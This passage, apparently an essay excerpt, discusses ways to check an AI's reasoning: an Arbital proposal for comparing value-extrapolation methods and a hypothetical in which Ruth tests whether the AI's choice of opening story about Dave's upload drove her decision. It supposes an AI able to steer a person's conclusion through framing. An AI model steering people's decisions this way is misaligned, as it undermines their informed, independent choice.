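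One way to check an AI's reasoning would be to look at where it leads. Arbital discusses an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more. It could keep their explicit moral theories, or discard these and start again from their feelings. Nobody can tell in advance which method would produce a horrifying result, so the article suggests letting one person look at both results and choose. It also gives a good objection, which is that an ancient Greek with this power might have rejected our world because people here care so little about a glorious death in battle.

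Ruth could instead check how easily the AI could have led her to a different conclusion. Suppose it predicts 1,000 conversations with her. In half of them it begins with the slow replacement of Dave's neurons, and in the other half with BioDave waking up in his old body beside his copy. If she signs in 480 of the first 500 and only 30 of the others, her decision depends mainly on which story she hears first. She could ask the AI the narrow question, "Would I have decided differently if you had started with the other story?" If it honestly answered yes, she would have reason not to trust her conclusion, but she would still have to sign or refuse.
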